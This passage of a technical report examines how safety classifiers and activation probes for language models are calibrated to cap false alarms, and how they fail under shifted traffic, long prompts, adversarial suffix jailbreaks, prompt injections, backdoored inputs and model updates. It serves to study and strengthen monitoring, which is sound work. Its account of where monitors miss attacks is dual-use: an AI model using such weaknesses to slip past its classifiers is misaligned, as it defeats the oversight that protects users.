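How much this lowers the detection rate depends on the ROC curve. With the normal scores from the simulation, the detection rate is 13.8% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 9.8% at 0.05%. Calibrating on 100,000 examples instead of 10,000 would recover most of the difference.

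### What the guarantee covers

The operator in this example can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most 0.1%, for outputs drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration sample. The remaining 5% is the risk of drawing a calibration sample that sets the threshold too low, in which case it stays too low until someone recalibrates. If the threshold was set on public chat logs, the guarantee holds only for traffic like those logs. Two later sections cover traffic that differs.

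The guarantee holds however poor the classifier is. A classifier that scored every output at random would satisfy it, but would detect no more than about 0.1% of harmful outputs. *SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for backdoored inputs, which are texts with a hidden trigger that makes a tampered model misbehave. One of the filters tested limits how many clean inputs it rejects. On a set of news articles in which 20% of inputs were backdoored, it rejected only 4.8% of the clean ones. But 20.8% of the inputs it accepted were backdoored, so it must have let through nearly all the backdoored inputs.

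Tong, Feng and Li point out that nobody can prove detection optimal without assumptions about the data. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* gives an example using COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, on which the umbrella algorithm held one error rate to 25% but put no limit on the other. The paper proposes letting the classifier withhold a verdict, which makes it possible to limit both error rates among the cases it decides.

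Developers can also lose the guarantee by trying several classifiers on the same calibration sample. Suppose they set a threshold for each of 20 classifiers and deploy the one that detects the most harmful outputs. A classifier whose threshold is too low by chance detects more of them, so this choice favours classifiers that break the cap. Dividing δ by 20 restores the guarantee. The minimum sample for a 0.1% cap then rises from 2,995 to 5,989 examples, and with 10,000 examples, at most 1 may exceed the threshold instead of 4.

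### A cap that holds on average

Many recent detectors use a weaker guarantee from conformal prediction, a family of methods that rank a new example among calibration examples. Bista and colleagues set their email thresholds this way. For a new output x they compute

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s(x)) / (n + 1)

and flag x when p(x) ≤ α. If x is benign and comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance of a flag is at most α.

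That chance averages over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. With 10,000 examples and a 0.1% cap, the conformal rule lets 9 calibration scores exceed the threshold. The true false-alarm rate is then 0.1% on average, but any particular threshold has a 46% chance of exceeding the cap. The umbrella algorithm lets only 4 scores exceed the threshold, which reduces the chance of exceeding the cap to 2.9%. For this reason, Liu and colleagues prefer the stricter guarantee when one kind of error is much more serious than the other. A company that recalibrates every week might accept the average guarantee, since the good and bad weeks would roughly cancel, but a company that sets its threshold only once should not rely on it.

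Bista and colleagues recalibrated their BERT classifier on random subsets of legitimate emails, with a 1% cap on false alarms. With subsets of 100 emails, the false-alarm rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With subsets of 1,000, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points. They recommend calibrating on at least 1,000 examples.

Even the average guarantee can improve greatly on ordinary tuning. The team also tuned a threshold for Claude Sonnet 4 on a mixed validation set, aiming for 1% false alarms, and got 4.0% on test emails. The conformal threshold lowered this to 0.8%, but detection fell by 6.3 points. Two standard methods for making scores behave more like probabilities left the 4.0% unchanged, because both preserve the ranking and, with so few distinct scores, the threshold stayed between the same two values.

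### Examples from the same user

The binomial bound assumes that calibration examples are independent, and examples from one user often are not. In an extreme case, 10,000 outputs come from 200 users, 50 each, and all of a user's outputs get the same score. The sample then contains only 200 independent scores. The umbrella algorithm would set the threshold at the highest user's score. That threshold would break a 0.1% cap with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%, instead of the 2.9% calculated from the binomial bound.

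Even mild dependence between examples can make the sample too small. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective sample size by dividing the actual size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of examples per user and ρ is the correlation between two examples from the same user. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.05, the 10,000 outputs are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, which is fewer than the minimum for a 0.1% cap.

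The best remedy is to draw outputs at random from the whole traffic of a service with many users, so that few users appear twice. An operator who has data from only a few users could keep one output from each, but that gives light and heavy users equal weight. If heavy users' outputs trigger false alarms more often, the false-alarm rate over all traffic will exceed the calibrated rate.

Treating each output as one example also solves the earlier problem of repeated checks as an output grows. The operator can record the highest score each benign output reaches at any check and calibrate the threshold on those maxima. The cap on false alarms then applies to the whole output, however much its checks overlap.

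Examples can also cluster by task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested probes that predict from a model's activations whether its answer to a question is correct. Each probe was trained on all tasks but one and tested on the remaining task, with a target of 30% false positives. The false-positive rate averaged 34% without calibration and 25% with conformal calibration. Rates varied widely between tasks, and a fifth of the calibrated results were still at 47% or higher. A variant designed for several tasks controlled the rate best, but its detection rate was substantially lower. Even thousands of calibration questions from ten tasks may provide little information about an eleventh task.

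### Harm hidden in the benign sample

An operator who samples ordinary traffic and labels it all benign may mislabel some harmful outputs. Their effect depends on how large their share of the sample is compared with the false-alarm cap. If 1 in 100,000 outputs is harmful, a sample of 10,000 would contain 0.1 of them on average, which hardly matters.

Suppose that 10 outputs in the sample (0.1%) are harmful and that the classifier scores every harmful output above every benign one. Only 4 examples may exceed the threshold, so the threshold falls among the harmful scores. The false-alarm rate stays under the cap, but this perfect classifier would detect only about 45% of harmful outputs on average, because the algorithm counts correctly flagged outputs as false alarms.

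Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, work out how large the error is. Let m₀ be the share of examples labelled benign that really are benign, and m₁ the share of examples labelled harmful that are really benign. At a given threshold, let ã and d̃ be the shares of the two labelled samples that the classifier flags. Then

ã = m₀a + (1 − m₀)d and d̃ = m₁a + (1 − m₁)d,

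and subtracting gives

ã − a = (1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁) · (d̃ − ã).

Everything on the right except m₀ and m₁ can be estimated from the mislabelled data. The corrected algorithm estimates this difference on examples reserved for this purpose, subtracts it from the umbrella algorithm's upper bound on ã, and picks the lowest threshold that keeps the result within the cap.

In one of their examples, benign and harmful scores are again normal with means 0 and 2, and 15% of each labelled sample belongs to the other class. A threshold of 2.52 flags 5% of the examples labelled benign, but only 0.6% of those that are actually benign. It detects 30% of harmful outputs, while a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would detect 64%. At 2.52, the classifier flags about 25.7% of the examples labelled harmful, which is 20.7 percentage points more than the 5% it flags among those labelled benign. The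 correction is therefore 0.15/0.70 × 20.7, or 4.4 percentage points, and subtracting it from 5% gives the true false-alarm rate of 0.6%.

If the operator overestimates the mislabelling, the correction lowers the threshold too far and false alarms exceed the cap. An unbiased estimate may be too high about half the time, and Yao and colleagues found that using unbiased estimates of m₀ and m₁ did not reliably keep false alarms under the cap. The operator therefore has to underestimate the mislabelling deliberately. The method also assumes that harmful outputs the labellers missed score like other harmful outputs. If they were missed because they were subtle, the classifier may score them low as well, and the correction will again be too large.

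A safety team could instead read the highest-scoring calibration examples and remove the harmful ones, since only a few dozen of the 10,000 affect the threshold. But if reviewers also remove harmless examples that look suspicious, they remove the cases that cause false alarms, and the threshold ends up too low. Automatic filtering can cause the same problem. Bista and colleagues warn that confirmed-legitimate emails are not a random sample, because a system cleared some of them automatically. If that system resembles the new classifier, the legitimate emails that are hardest to classify will be missing.

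### Saving data with a model of the scores

The umbrella algorithm sets aside benign examples that could have helped train the classifier. This matters little when harmless traffic is plentiful, but more if an operator wants to cap misses, because the held-out examples must then be harmful. Tong, Xia and colleagues describe the same difficulty in medicine. A well-known lung cancer data set has only 31 patients with mesothelioma, but capping the rate of missed cases at 5% would require holding out 59.

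They avoid the minimum by assuming that the features of both classes have normal distributions with the same covariances. The best score is then a weighted sum of the features, and a formula gives its threshold. Under this assumption, they also prove that the detection rate of one of their classifiers, which keeps the umbrella threshold, approaches the best possible as the training data grow. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers*, use the same model to avoid splitting the data. They work out how the estimated classifier's error fluctuates, and set the threshold from the same data that trained it.

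These savings depend on the assumption holding far out in the tail. If benign scores are normal, a threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the mean gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If they follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which looks similar near the centre, the same threshold gives about 0.5%. An operator would need thousands of benign examples to notice the difference, and with that many examples, the umbrella algorithm works without the assumption.

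### Recent detectors for language models

Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, apply the likelihood ratio itself to a language model's internal activations, to tell AI-written text from human writing. They add a learned vector to the activations that pushes the two classes apart, fit a simple distribution to each class, and use the logarithm of the ratio as the score. Human-written text alone sets the threshold. They prove that with probability 1 − δ the true false-alarm rate differs from α by at most

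√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) + 1/n.

For 10,000 calibration texts and δ = 5%, this margin is 1.4 percentage points. That is reasonable for a 10% cap, but with a 0.1% cap it only guarantees a false-alarm rate below about 1.5%. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 points would take more than 1.8 million texts. The binomial bound needs far fewer texts when the cap is strict, because it accounts for the fact that counts of rare events vary less than counts of common ones. *Steer-to-Detect* could use it without changing the detector.

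The detector ranks texts very well when training and test texts come from the same AI model. After training on 512 pairs of human and AI texts, it detected 100% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It detected 83% of texts by Claude Instant, a model absent from its training. These figures come from the test set's ROC curve, so they show how well the detector ranks texts, not whether a threshold fixed in advance would keep false alarms under the cap. The detection rates reported at 0.01% false alarms are also rough, because they rely on interpolation from test sets with 1,000 human texts.

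*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) combines several scores into one detector. It converts each score into a conformal p-value, using prompts on which the model did not hallucinate, and compares the sorted p-values with a series of thresholds. If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate stays at or below α with probability 1 − δ.

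Hu and colleagues' method, SAFER, needs no labelled attacks. It compares how often a score occurs in a clean sample with how often it occurs in the unlabelled traffic to be filtered. In the notation used here, the traffic contains a given score (1 − π) + πL times as often as the clean sample does, where L is that score's likelihood ratio. This factor rises with L, so it ranks scores in the same order as L does. SAFER then accepts the inputs most likely to be clean, and stops when the estimated share of backdoored inputs among those accepted reaches a limit. This share depends on prevalence and is neither the miss rate nor the false-alarm rate.

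The guarantee holds only as the sample size grows to infinity. With a 10% limit and 20% of inputs backdoored, SAFER stayed within the limit in 20 of 24 combinations of attack, data set and score on a BERT model, and the worst result was 11.7%. The method seems much less suited to rare harm, because at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, clean and mixed traffic would look almost identical, and accepting everything would already satisfy most limits.

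Some AI judges give only a verdict of "block" or "allow", with no score. The operator then has no threshold to move, but can still change the judge's instructions. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) cap the miss rate this way in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*. Their simpler method uses training data to write 20 candidate prompts, then tests each on held-out attacks. It divides the allowed failure probability of 10% among the candidates, and certifies a prompt if the resulting upper confidence bound on its miss rate is below the cap. It then picks the certified prompt that blocks the fewest benign inputs. A second method rewrites prompts in response to the certification results, and limits what it learns from the held-out attacks so that the guarantee still holds.

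The formula for the minimum sample is the same as before, with attacks in place of benign examples. Certifying one of 20 prompts for a 10% miss rate takes at least 51 attacks, and the judge must catch all 51. A 0.1% miss rate would take at least 5,296.

Jawad and colleagues tested miss-rate caps of 10%, 20% and 30% on two collections of prompt injections, which are attempts to slip instructions to a model through its input. Every certified prompt stayed within its cap on fresh test data. The simpler method could not certify any prompt in 4 of 12 settings, while the second method succeeded in all 12. On the harder collection, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a 10% cap, the simpler method's prompt missed 6% of attacks and blocked 16% of benign inputs, while the second method's prompt missed 2% and blocked 42%.

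## Controlled experiments with a fixed threshold on changed inputs

The guarantees in the previous section assume that new outputs come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. In practice, an operator sets a threshold on one month's traffic and applies it to the next month's. By then harm may have become more or less common, harmless users may be doing different things, or harmful outputs may look different.

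### What each change does to the rule

This example returns to the four-grade judge, with a 1% cap and the optimal rule, which flags all of grade 4 and a third of grade 3. In one hypothetical shift, benign traffic moves to grade probabilities of 0.880, 0.080, 0.025 and 0.015. In another, harmful outputs move to 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.10.

| What changes | False alarms, old rule | Detection, old rule | Best detection under a 1% cap |
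|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Prevalence | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Benign traffic | 2.3% | 50% | 26.7% |
| Harmful outputs | 1% | 30% | 40% |

A change in prevalence does not affect either rate, because each is measured within one class. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* proves the same for rules that may withhold a verdict. The judge's rule also stays optimal, because neither the likelihood ratio nor the cap depends on prevalence. But if harmful outputs rose from almost none to 1% of traffic, this rule would flag 1.49% of all outputs. An operator who mistook that figure for the false-alarm rate would raise the threshold just when harm had become more common.

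A change in benign traffic can push the false-alarm rate above the cap α. The new rate is Σ P′(x)φ(x), where P′ is the new benign distribution. The rate can grow by at most the largest factor by which any output became more common among benign cases, which is 3 here, for grade 4. Resetting the threshold brings the rate back to 1%, but detection falls to 26.7% because high grades are now weaker evidence of harm.

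A change in harmful outputs cannot affect the false-alarm rate, so an operator who checks only benign traffic will not notice it. In the example, grade 3 now has a likelihood ratio of 40 and grade 4 has one of 20, so the old ranking is wrong. The best rule now flags two thirds of grade 3 and none of grade 4, which no threshold on the old ranking can reproduce.

### The Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues tested many of these changes at once. Their probes use activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts requesting help with cyberattacks. The study leaves outputs to future work. The reasoning about the three changes applies to any text a classifier reads, and outputs also vary in length, so the lessons about length probably carry over. The error rates do not carry over, because few outputs are as long as the study's longest prompts, and an output can be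 a refusal.

The team kept some kinds of prompt out of training on purpose:

| Kind of prompt | Training | Setting the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Benign security questions, multi-turn conversations | yes | no | yes |
| Long prompts, known jailbreaks, attacks rewritten as stories | no | no | yes |

The ordinary prompts also changed, with those for training coming from one Google product and those for validation and testing from another. None of the validation prompts involved coding, while all of the test prompts did. To build long prompts, the team surrounded a short request with related code from public repositories. The benign long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads). In the attacks, the harmful request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.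 The team discarded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because the underlying request also appeared in the training data.

All the probes score individual tokens or short stretches of text, and they differ mainly in how they combine the scores. The mean linear probe averages the token scores. An attention probe takes an average with learned weights. A MultiMax probe has several "heads" that score tokens differently, and it adds up each head's highest score in the prompt. The rolling attention probe, which the team selected for further work, takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it, tried about 2,500 designs and produced one similar to MultiMax. For each design, the team trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on the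 validation data.

The study set its thresholds with weights of 50 on false alarms for ordinary prompts, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms for benign security questions. The weight of 2 had no effect, because only ordinary short prompts and short attacks had validation data. The other two weights amount to minimising 50a + 5(1 − d), where a is the false-alarm rate and d is the detection rate, which is the same as maximising d − 10a. This is the dual problem's calculation with the multiplier on false alarms fixed at 10 and no cap. With that multiplier, the four-grade judge would flag all of grades 3 and 4, for a false-alarm rate of 2%. With a multiplier of 50, which the team's first weights imply, it would flag only grade 4, for a rate of 0.5%. Choosing a multiplier selects a point on the ROC curve, and that point determines the false-alarm rate. With the weights of 50 and 5, the study's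 probes had false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 1.88% on ordinary short test prompts.

These are the main results, in per cent:

| Classifier | Short benign flagged | Long benign flagged | Benign security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 11.41 | 13.69 | 63.32 | 99.13 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.07 | 9.98 | 35.91 | 87.88 |
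| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 7.04 | 9.40 | 29.34 | 1.34 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 16.78 | 11.37 | 5.41 | 1.73 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.76 | 4.70 | 15.31 | 30.50 | 0.4 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12 | 82.14 | 6.04 | 9.51 | 20.85 | 0.0 |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 0.7 | 1.23 | 6.71 | 8.58 | 26.25 | 3.03 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.1 | 1.72 | 5.37 | 9.74 | 32.05 | 4.76 |
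| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 0.7 | 14.09 | 8.58 | 13.51 | 6.06 |

The study also combines the rates in each row into one overall test error. Those totals match a weight of 2 on misses, not the stated 5, so it is safer to compare the separate rates.

The mean linear probe missed 99.13% of long attacks, because one harmful request barely moves an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long attack, but the threshold that flagged 1.12% of short benign prompts flagged 82.14% of long ones. The paper introduces MultiMax to fix attention probes that flag too many long prompts, but in its results the ordinary attention probe flagged no long benign prompts and missed most of the long attacks.

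Training the attention probe on long prompts as well cut its miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%. It also raised the training cost 22-fold, because the activations for so many tokens do not fit in the accelerators' memory. The two miss rates may come from different test sets, since the other classifiers' miss rates on long attacks all correspond to whole numbers of misses out of 231 and 1.34% does not. However, the drop is far too large for a difference in test sets to explain.

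The rolling attention probe came close to this result when trained only on short prompts. So did AlphaEvolve's probe, but the search that found it used some long prompts to score candidates, so it is a weaker test of generalising from short text. Kramár and colleagues also used a probe on all prompts and sent only the uncertain cases, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on every prompt, though the error bars were wide.

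The attention probe flagged none of the 812 long benign prompts in the test set, but even that is weak evidence that it would meet a strict cap on false alarms. A probe with a true false-alarm rate of 0.37% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them.

### Does taking a maximum cause the false alarms?

The maximum score over 900,000 tokens is more likely to be high than the maximum over a few hundred, just as repeated checks on a growing output make a false alarm more likely. Models like Gemini process text from left to right, so code that follows a request cannot change the scores of the request's own tokens. The added code can therefore raise the maximum but not lower it, while it moves the average towards the code's typical score.

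The results fit this account. All ten probes that take a maximum flagged a larger share of long benign prompts than of short ones, while the two averaging probes trained only on short prompts flagged a smaller share. When the team trained attention probes as usual but replaced the weighted average with a maximum at test time, the false-alarm rate on long prompts rose from 0% to 43.97%, and the miss rate on long attacks fell from 87.88% to 0%. This comparison nearly isolates the cause, but the team chose the best training run and the threshold separately for each version, so other things may have differed slightly.

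The number of tokens cannot be the whole explanation, though. If token scores were independent and had the same distribution in short and long prompts, a prompt with k times as many tokens would have a false-alarm rate of

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ,

where a is the rate on short prompts. The 20-head MultiMax result implies a k of about 150, while the rolling attention probe's implies a k of less than 2. Both probes read the same prompts, so the true ratio of lengths cannot explain both. The pattern also held at the stricter thresholds from the team's first weights, which imply a k of about 190 for the first design and again less than 2 for the second. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum seems to remove most of the problem, perhaps because false alarms come from isolated spikes.

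Those spikes may depend on what the added text contains. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that react to single high-risk words and so flag harmless text, such as game players' discussions of strategy. A large code repository probably contains many such words, and one is enough to trigger a probe that takes a maximum. Someone could pad the same requests with many copies of one harmless file, and then with the same amount of varied code, to separate the effect of length from that of content. Kramár and colleagues report no such test.

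The maximum is still worth using despite these problems. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared ways of combining token scores to detect hallucinations (false statements made up by a model). Taking the maximum gave the best ranking in all six conditions, and with one model its lead over averaging grew from 8.1 points on shorter answers to 12.1 on longer ones. Those comparisons were between answers with the same length limit, whereas the problems arise when one threshold is applied to very different lengths. An operator knows how long each prompt is and could set a separate threshold for each range of lengths, but each range would need its own calibration sample, with at least 2,995 benign prompts for a 0.1% cap.

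### Curated prompts and real users

A much milder change in benign traffic can also push false alarms above the cap. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested five jailbreak detectors on four open models. They set each threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied it to prompts from real users. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of stored benign and malicious examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the benign prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations exceeded 5% false alarms.

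With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise the rate to about 9%, but most results were higher. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower rates than calibrating on Dolly, so the source of the prompts mattered as well as their number.

Recalibrating on real-user prompts lowered MTK's false-alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. On Llama 2, its average detection rate across twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the original detection had depended on flagging far more benign prompts than the cap allowed.

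The low detection rates had two causes. SAA attacks add a specially chosen string of characters to a harmful request. On Llama 2, MTK gave a random SAA attack a higher score than a random benign prompt 94% of the time, yet it detected only 11.4% of these attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. It ranked the attacks well, but most of them scored just below the threshold, and it detected all of them when the false-alarm rate rose to 7.6%. On Llama 3, another detector, HiddenDetect, gave the SAA attack the higher score only 9% of the time. No sensible threshold could fix that, because the detector usually ranked these attacks as safer than benign prompts.

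A formal confidence bound does not protect against such changes. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used a bound like the umbrella algorithm's to set thresholds for monitoring an AI agent. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and any alarm on a safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. Thresholds meant to keep false alarms within 10% produced false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases, which Gao describes as a mismatch between calibration and test. In another setting, Gao had 23 independent benign cases, but a 10% cap requires at least 29 at 95% confidence, so the procedure set no threshold.

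### Likelihood ratios under covariate shift

In a covariate shift, some outputs become more common and others rarer, but the probability that any given output is harmful stays the same. Suppose output x becomes w(x) times as common in traffic overall. Then P′(x) is proportional to w(x)P(x) and Q′(x) to w(x)Q(x), so w(x) cancels:

Q′(x)/P′(x) = c · Q(x)/P(x),

with the same constant c for every output. The true likelihood ratio therefore still ranks outputs correctly, and only the threshold has to move. A learned score may not be so lucky, because it can be badly wrong about outputs that were rare in training.

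Heng and Soh (2025) tested ratio-based scores under this kind of shift in *Know When to Abstain*, a paper for ICLR 2026. They studied when a classifier should decline to answer, so the two distributions are of inputs it gets right and inputs it gets wrong. One of their scores compares an input's distance to training examples the classifier got right with its distance to those it got wrong. They tested it on photographs mixed with sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted images.

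The existing version of this score, which ignores the wrong answers, gave an error rate of 9.8% on accepted images, averaged over all acceptance rates. Using both sets of examples lowered it to 5.9%. A simple confidence score did slightly better, at 5.7%, and combining the two reached 5.0%. On shifted Amazon reviews, the best combination only lowered the error rate to 13.6%, from 13.9% with a standard confidence score. These averages cover every possible threshold, so they support the claim about ranking but don't show whether a threshold fixed in advance would keep its error rate. A classifier's mistakes may also be easier or harder to recognise than harmful text.

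An operator can in principle correct the threshold without new labels. They estimate how much more or less common each benign calibration example has become, weight its score by that factor, and choose the lowest threshold at which the examples scoring above it carry at most a share α of the total weight. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried a related method on four safety classifiers. The weights came from a simple model trained to tell old inputs from new ones using the classifiers' internal representations.

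For three of the four classifiers, the model separated calibration examples from new ones perfectly, so every calibration example received the same minimum weight and the reweighting corrected nothing. Compressing the representations to 32 numbers helped. For Llama Guard, the share of new examples whose true label was among those the method allowed rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, against a target of 90%. But the weights became so uneven that the 300 calibration examples gave only as much information as about 20 equally weighted ones, far too few for a strict cap on false alarms. Because all the calibration examples were benign and all the new ones were harmful, the experiment did not test whether reweighting restores a false-alarm rate.

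Reweighting can't account for long prompts if the calibration sample contains only short ones, because there are no long prompts to give more weight to. The operator then needs fresh data. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025) study how to combine fresh data with old data when both distributions have changed. Their procedure benefits from the old data when they are informative and adapts when they are not.

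### Recalibrating over time

The simplest remedy is to collect recent benign traffic and set the threshold again. Leong did this for a drift alarm, which signals a change in a classifier's scores and does not flag content. Its false-alarm rate was 4.3% on benign prompts like those used to calibrate it. The rate rose to 23.4% on a mixture that also included general chat, code and creative writing, then fell to 2.6% after recalibration on that mixture.

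Frequent recalibration also makes it more likely that at least one threshold will break the cap. Suppose an operator draws 10,000 new benign examples every week and applies the umbrella algorithm with a 0.1% cap, so that each threshold has a 2.9% chance of being too low. Over a year, the chance that at least one threshold breaks the cap is about 78%. To hold that chance to 5%, the operator would have to divide δ by 52, as when trying several classifiers on one sample. Gao warns that a certificate for one threshold does not cover a series of redeployments.

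The classifier also changes, because security companies constantly retrain detectors to keep up with new threats. A score of 0.9 from the new version may not mean what it did before. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) converts scores to a scale on which each value corresponds to a fixed false-alarm rate, so systems that use the scores can keep their thresholds. On one held-out data set, the relative difference between the actual and intended rates was at most 2.3% for rates between 0.1% and 10%, and was 7.2% at a rate of 0.01%. The method works as long as benign traffic stays fairly stable, which Berlin considers typical of security work.

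A probe's inputs also change whenever developers update the monitored model, because the probe reads that model's activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained four kinds of probe on two open models, then updated the models without changing the probes. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did little harm. Fine-tuning the models with small add-on components substantially worsened the probes' ranking in about 43% of cases. Across all the updates, the median probe for harmful requests lost 10 percentage points of detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. Resetting the threshold would not have recovered this loss, because the measure already allows for a new threshold. Realigning the updated model's activations with the old ones required no labels and repaired all 111 cases that needed it in Duan's repair experiment.

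These experiments introduce a change and measure its effect, and none follows one service's users over months. Even Leong's "temporal" condition inserts a public collection of jailbreaks at a chosen point in a stream of harmless prompts.

### The traffic mix and unseen harm

An offline test gives an error rate for each kind of prompt, but the overall false-alarm rate also depends on how common each kind is. Suppose benign traffic contained only short and long prompts like those in the Gemini study. If 1% were long, the 20-head MultiMax probe would flag 1.9% of all benign prompts and the rolling attention probe 0.7%. If 10% were long, they would flag 9.2% and 0.75%. Real traffic also contains prompts of intermediate length and long documents that are not code. Tehabsim and colleagues similarly regard ToxicChat and WildChat as useful stand-ins for real traffic but not as representative of every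 service.

Unseen kinds of harm are a more serious gap, because collecting more ordinary traffic does not fill it. If a share u of harmful outputs belongs to kinds missing from the test set, and the classifier detects a share d of the rest, its overall detection rate is between (1 − u)d and (1 − u)d + u. If d is 90% and u is 20%, the rate is between 72% and 92%. The test set cannot be used to estimate u, and people who adapt their attacks to the classifier can increase u.

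## Measurements on deployed classifiers

Live traffic contains everything users send, including the kinds of harm missing from a test set, but it is unlabeled. A company can easily count how many outputs its classifier flags, but it takes more work to find out how many of those flags were correct and how much harm the classifier missed.

### What a flag rate can show

The flag rate f is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags. It mixes correct flags with false alarms:

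f = πd + (1 − π)a.

Since d lies between 0 and 1, a company that knows the prevalence π can bound a between (f − π)/(1 − π) and f/(1 − π). At a flag rate of 0.05%, the false-alarm rate is between 0.049% and 0.05% if 1 output in 100,000 is harmful, and between 0.02% and 0.05% if 3 in 10,000 are. Even without knowing π, the company can treat f as an upper limit on a, as long as the classifier flags harmful outputs at least as often as benign ones.

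The flag rate alone does not show how much harmful output a classifier misses. If 1 in 100,000 outputs is harmful, a classifier that catches every harmful output and has a false-alarm rate of 0.049% has the same flag rate as one that catches none and has a false-alarm rate of 0.05%.

A company can estimate the false-alarm rate a by reading a sample of the flagged outputs. If a share r of flags is correct, then a = (1 − r)f/(1 − π), and the harm caught makes up a share rf of all traffic. To get the detection rate, the company also needs to know how much harm it missed, and that harm is scattered through the unflagged traffic. In the example near the start of this report, ten million exchanges contained 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed 10. A reviewer reading unflagged exchanges at random would find about one miss per million. Reading three million and finding none would show,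 with 95% confidence, that misses make up less than one in a million. Few companies would pay for that, so they estimate detection on collections of known attacks.

### The Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed production figures. Its Constitutional Classifiers get their name from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed, from which a language model generates the training examples. The first version, described in 2025, refused 0.38% of production traffic and added about 23% to computing costs, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They compare four later systems aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

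| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last figure comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a classifier scores live traffic but its verdicts don't affect users. This keeps users from rephrasing after a refusal, which would change the traffic being measured.

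Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates are close if attempts to get weapons information are much rarer than 1 in 2,000 queries. If such attempts made up 0.02% of traffic and the system caught 90% of them, the false-alarm rate would be 0.032%.

Anthropic also describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The new design probably accounts for little of that drop, because Anthropic's later implementation of the old two-classifier design (first row of the table) already refused only 0.073%. More than nine tenths of the drop therefore came before the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe was introduced. Different thresholds, training data or traffic could all have contributed.

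The thresholds in the first two rows were meant to give a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, but the systems refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. The difference between public chat logs and real traffic raised the false-alarm rate in some of the previous section's experiments, but here it lowered the rate. The cascade's rate is lower partly by design, because Cunningham and colleagues set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat on its own, and adding a first stage can only remove flags. Users benefit from the lower rates, but if 0.1% was tolerable, the company could have lowered the thresholds and caught more harmful content.

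Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two ordinary classifiers to the same 0.1% rate on WildChat, but the probe still flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did, a difference that can't be seen in the average rate.

### A second look in place of a coin

In the production system, a probe scores every exchange as the model writes. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system refuses an exchange only after combining both scores. It refuses 0.05% of traffic, or about 1 in 110 escalated exchanges.

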